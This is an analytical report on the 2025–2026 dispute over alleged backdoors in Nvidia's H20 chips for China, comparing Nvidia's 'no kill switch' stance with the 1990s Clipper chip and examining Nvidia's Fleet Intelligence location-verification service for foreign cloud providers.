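Chinese officials had some reason to worry even if the H20 had no backdoor. People close to the CAC feared that the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips remotely, according to *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), an analysis based on the consultancy The Asia Group's advice to clients. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors. Geopolitechs also saw the American push for location verification as the CAC's key reason for the summons. On this view, the CAC was objecting to what American politicians might require next.

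Chen put more weight on politics. Nvidia had been selling H20s in China since late 2023, so he read the sudden concern as a signal, aimed largely at a domestic audience, that China could walk away from a deal. The summons came two days after US and Chinese negotiators finished a round of trade talks in Stockholm. TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* noted that China had also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, which gave it another way to put pressure on the company. But the timing doesn't establish that the motive was political, because the American tracking proposals were also new that summer.

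Offence at a US official's remarks may also have played a part. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Notebookcheck, senior Chinese officials found his remarks "insulting", and within a week the CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders. If that account is right, the CAC was discouraging purchases before it asked Nvidia for an explanation, so Nvidia's answer may not have mattered much.

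Others see the summons as help for Chinese chipmakers. Officials asked Chinese companies why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited in Harici's *China warns tech giants like Tencent and ByteDance*. MLex's *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025) said the pressure was speeding up a shift to domestic suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology clashed with Beijing's push for self-reliance. US officials had made that clash explicit by saying that H20 sales could curb Huawei's growth. Yuyuantiantan also gave reasons to avoid the H20 that were unrelated to backdoors, complaining that the chip was slow and fell short of Chinese energy-efficiency standards.

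These motives are compatible, and different officials may have held different ones. The later restrictions fit the industrial motive best, because they also covered chips that the CAC had not raised concerns about in its July notice.

### What happened to Nvidia's sales in China

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for work related to government or national security, as one would expect if the security concern was real. But it also affected AMD, Nvidia's American rival, according to a source cited in Asia Business Daily's *China Issues Guidance to Companies Restricting Use of Nvidia H20*. Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases* relayed a report by The Information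 of a tougher order, which required ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all Nvidia chip purchases.

Chen had expected H20 sales to remain strong, but within two weeks that forecast looked too optimistic. The reports show that officials discouraged orders, but not how many sales Nvidia lost as a result. In September the CAC told companies to stop testing and cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

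By 2026 the dispute had moved on to the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January the US government began considering applications to export it to China case by case, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

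In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. For comparison, Nvidia's sales of all products to China were $17 billion, or 13% of its total sales, in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

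### Whether a tracking mandate would drive buyers away

Opponents of a mandate can cite the summons as an early warning, because the CAC used an American bill still in committee as a reason to distrust an American product. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government-relations strategist, told Asia Times that any tracking system would immediately become a security weakness and that the burden would fall on responsible US chipmakers. A foreign buyer with a choice of suppliers might well prefer a chip without a tracking system.

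But China is a poor test of this argument. Beijing discouraged purchases in 2025 and 2026, when no US tracking mandate was in force, and it had its own chip industry to support. The United States also keeps its most advanced chips out of China, so a mandate would mostly affect customers elsewhere, such as data-centre companies in Malaysia. Few of those customers' governments have a domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

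Supporters reply that American firms are already losing customers because of the existing controls. CNAS argued that broad export bans harm US companies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without them, whereas on-chip checks would let officials restrict particular users instead. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that location checks would separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that needed investigation. Honest buyers could then expect less suspicion. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on Washington loosening other rules in return, which the Chip Security Act would not require.

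Offering access in exchange for controls can also increase distrust. CNAS had suggested easing export rules for lower-risk Chinese customers if chipmakers added security features. Yuyuantiantan cited that suggestion as a reason to distrust Washington's decision to allow H20 sales again. The inference is weak, because the H20 was on the market before the CNAS report came out and the trade talks explain the decision better, but a Chinese buyer can't easily rule it out.

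Remote shutdown is a greater threat to buyers than a location check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies politics as the main obstacle to remote disabling, because many states would refuse to give another country that leverage. A mandate limited to location should therefore reduce sales less than one that includes a kill switch, provided buyers trust that a kill switch won't be added later.

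Customers' response to Nvidia's new location rule for foreign neoclouds will soon provide better evidence. As of early December 2026, the rule was too new to show whether any would switch to another supplier. Nvidia would be unlikely to impose the rule if it expected many neoclouds to leave, but it acted under heavy pressure from Congress, days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported.

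## Nvidia's August 2025 post, the Clipper chip and Nvidia's later tracking software

On 5 August 2025, five days after the CAC's summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, expanded on the company's brief denial in a post on its blog titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip at issue) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". With "do not" he was answering the CAC, which suspected that the H20 already had them, and with "should not" he was answering American politicians who might require them.

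Reber does not mention China, the Chip Security Act or location verification in the post. He argues against controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", which the bill did not require. The bill did require a location check, and readers could not tell from the post whether Nvidia objected to that too.

### Reber's argument

Reber's first objection is that letting a manufacturer or a government switch chips off remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who stole the credentials could do the same. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two of Nvidia's own code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

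He then argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security layers several safeguards so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system, whereas one stolen key might stop every chip that accepts it. Nvidia's GPUs run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so the harm could spread widely. But Nvidia already has a similar secret to protect, because its recent chips load only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and a thief with the signing key could do much of the same damage. That risk is a reason not to add another such secret, but Reber's claim that single-point controls are "always a bad idea" is too strong, since Nvidia relies on one itself.

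Reber also predicts in the post that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". His only evidence that customers would react this way is the Clipper chip, a US government encryption scheme from the 1990s.

Finally, Reber addresses the argument that GPUs could have something like the "find my phone" and remote wipe features that phone owners willingly use. He replies that those are optional software features under the user's control, while a hardware kill switch is permanent and outside the user's control, like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The distinction is sensible, but it combines properties that don't always occur together. Software can be compulsory, and a manufacturer can put a shutdown function in firmware without changing the hardware.

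Reber is wrong to say that until recently everyone agreed that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them. Since 1994 a US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, has required phone companies to build in a way for police to carry out wiretaps. In 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several of those companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered surveillance. That breach would have been a better example for Reber than Clipper, because attackers exploited access that the government had required.

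### What the Clipper chip was and why it failed

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993, as a voluntary way to encrypt phone calls without defeating wiretaps. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept classified. Its distinctive feature was key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can obtain them. It worked like this:

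1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to each of two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a unit of the Treasury. Neither part was any use alone.
2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip also sent a short block of data, the law enforcement access field, which contained the temporary key in a form that only the chip's own key could unlock.
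3. Police with legal authority to tap the line could read the serial number from that block, collect both parts of the chip's key, recover the temporary key and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that users could send a bogus access field, which kept police from recovering the key, and still have the Clipper chip encrypt their calls. The NSA replied that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably choose a simpler method.

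That reply points to the larger weakness, which was that Clipper was voluntary and free encryption software with no escrow, such as PGP, was already available. Outside experts could not freely examine the classified cipher, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that American agencies could tap. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did. Hardly anyone outside government bought it, and by 1996 the plan had failed. Blaze's finding damaged the scheme's reputation, but it would probably have failed anyway for lack of buyers.

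Reber's summary of this history is only partly right. He writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. But the best-known flaw, in the access field, let the phone's own users escape the escrow rather than letting outsiders read their messages. His claim that the scheme created central vulnerabilities is better supported, since the two escrow databases would have been valuable targets, although there is no public record of anyone stealing keys from them. His claim that the backdoor undermined users' confidence has the most support.

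### Comparing Clipper with a kill switch and a location check

The comparison depends on what each system keeps secret and what a thief could do with that secret. The last column assumes the signed, timed exchange between a chip and a landmark server.

| | Clipper's key escrow | Kill switch | Timed location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the secret? | A copy of every chip's encryption key | The credential that authorises a shutdown | The key with which a chip signs its replies |
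| Who holds it? | Two government agencies | The manufacturer or a regulator | The chip |
| What could a thief do with it? | Decrypt calls after intercepting them | Disable chips, perhaps many at once | Fake replies from that chip |
| Does the owner know? | Yes, the scheme was public | Not necessarily | Yes, if the law or the seller discloses it |
| Can the maker update it? | Not without replacing the chip | Yes if it is in firmware, no if it is in the circuitry | The software yes, the chip's key usually not |

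Reber's argument applies well to a kill switch, which, like escrow, gives an outsider a power over the owner's equipment that somebody else could steal. A location check gives an outsider much less power. A hacker who took over a landmark server could learn roughly where some chips were, and might make them wrongly pass or fail the check, but could not read a customer's data or stop a computation.

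The flaw Blaze found has a closer parallel in location checks than in kill switches. Someone who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer the landmark server from a nearby machine while the chip itself was in China. Exporters and BIS would then be falsely reassured, just as police would have had a useless access field. Clipper is therefore more relevant to whether location checks would catch dishonest owners than to whether they would endanger honest ones.

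### Whether a location mandate would repeat Clipper's faults

A critic of the mandate can still make a good case from Clipper. Like Clipper, the mandate would make a product serve the government as well as its owner. It would burden honest buyers, while a smuggler could avoid it by disconnecting the chip. Someone would also have to keep the results, and a register of where every advanced AI chip is and who uses it would be very useful to a spy or saboteur.

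The critic's best point is that location checks could expand. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained government documents showing that the FBI and other agencies had concluded before Clipper's launch that technical solutions would work only if the law made them compulsory. Similarly, once every exported chip had to respond to an approved server, Congress could add further duties fairly easily. Brass and Aarne had already suggested region locking in their 2024 proposal.

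Supporters of location checks can reply that nothing in the system unlocks the owner's data or controls the owner's machine. They can also publish the whole method so that outsiders can look for flaws, whereas the government kept Skipjack classified until 1998. Criminals could defeat Clipper by using other encryption, such as PGP. Disconnecting a chip doesn't defeat a location check in the same way, because an inspector can investigate when a registered chip stops replying.

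The supporters have the stronger argument on security, but their reply doesn't address the fear that Congress might later expand the requirements, which engineering can't settle. An outright statutory ban on remote shutdown would help, but the June 2026 text stops short of one. Buyers' distrust is harder to judge from Clipper, because people who disliked that chip could use free software instead. A data-centre company in Malaysia has fewer alternatives to an Nvidia chip, and AMD's advanced chips fall under the same American export rules.

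### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025, four months after Reber's post, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software, already demonstrated privately, that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software would estimate location by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, with accuracy similar to that of other internet-based methods, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

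Nvidia's own announcement that month presented the product as a way to monitor the health of a data centre's GPUs. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that could read data from the chips but not change how they worked, and repeated that Nvidia's GPUs had no kill switches, backdoors or "hardware tracking technology". It did not mention location verification. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers would not opt in.

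The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By early November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia was making cloud providers in the region join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits".

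### What Fleet Intelligence collects and checks

The operator installs a small agent program on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service readings of power use, temperature, memory, workload levels and errors, along with driver and firmware details. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, which covers an early version of the service, gave a default data retention period of 365 days. Nvidia published the agent's source code as *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), so operators can inspect what it collects, though they cannot inspect Nvidia's side of the service in the same way.

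Attestation then checks whether the chip is genuine. Nvidia said when it released the service that the agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs using certificates stored on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it. A pass is good evidence that a real, unmodified Nvidia chip replied, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

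How the service establishes location is much less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that it uses server telemetry and communication delays, which fits the technology Nvidia confirmed in 2025. But the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, which run to version 1.9, list no check based on communication delays. They do mention location fields for machines and for "compute zones", which operators use to group machines by place. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a machine's zone comes from the agent, and Nvidia's *Usage* shows that the operator can type in the zone when enrolling the machine.

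Fleet Intelligence can produce an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which Nvidia's *Reports* recommends for regulatory compliance. The signature proves that Nvidia's service generated the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that every entry was true. If an operator labelled a machine in China as being in Johor, and nothing else checked the label, Nvidia would sign the false entry. A timed check would do much to prevent this, so auditors need to know whether the compulsory version includes one.

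The agent runs on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the 2020 Ampere generation onward, so it can monitor an H100 or H200. But it cannot obtain signed proof of those chips' identity, because attestation covers only newer generations.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 deployed data-centre GPUs. It did not say how many of them are new enough to support attestation, or how many belong to foreign neoclouds.

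### What Nvidia left unsaid

Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia also did not say whether the requirement applies to chips that neoclouds already own, or what happens to a company that refuses. An operator can unenrol a machine with a single command, after which the agent stops sending data. Nvidia has not explained whether it would treat that as a breach or tell BIS. The announcement describes customers verifying their own products for audits, but not Nvidia reporting a missing chip to the government.

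The requirement also covers only neoclouds. It could apply to a company like Megaspeed, which bought servers to rent them out, but not to a front company that claims to be buying for its own use and then ships the hardware to China. For those sales, Nvidia still depends on its other checks, including the site visits after shipment that it says will continue.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He was more worried that the new American licensing rules would slow business with honest customers. He sells hardware rather than running a neocloud, so his view is weak evidence about buyers. Still, it suggests that some of the market will accept tracking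 in exchange for access, which Reber's argument about trust does not account for.

### Whether the requirement contradicts the post

Much of Reber's post still holds under the new rule. Fleet Intelligence is a disclosed product, its agent only reads data, and Nvidia has announced no function for shutting down a chip, so these facts do not make it a kill switch or a secret backdoor.

But Reber accepted monitoring software because it was optional and under the user's control. Nvidia has kept his objection to remote shutdown, but the software will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. These companies can still read the agent's code and decide whether to buy from Nvidia, so in a sense they give informed consent, but they do so as customers accepting the terms of a supplier that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips.

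Nvidia could answer that a company's sales condition differs from a government mandate because the company designs the system, can change or withdraw it, and need not build whatever a regulator later asks for. That difference matters to Nvidia, but probably less to a data-centre owner in Malaysia, because the system's stated purpose is still to supply evidence for US government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

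A later version of the agent could in principle do more than read data, because the program runs with administrator rights on the customer's servers. Operators can guard against this by checking the published code and refusing an update they dislike, if Nvidia's terms let them keep running the older version.
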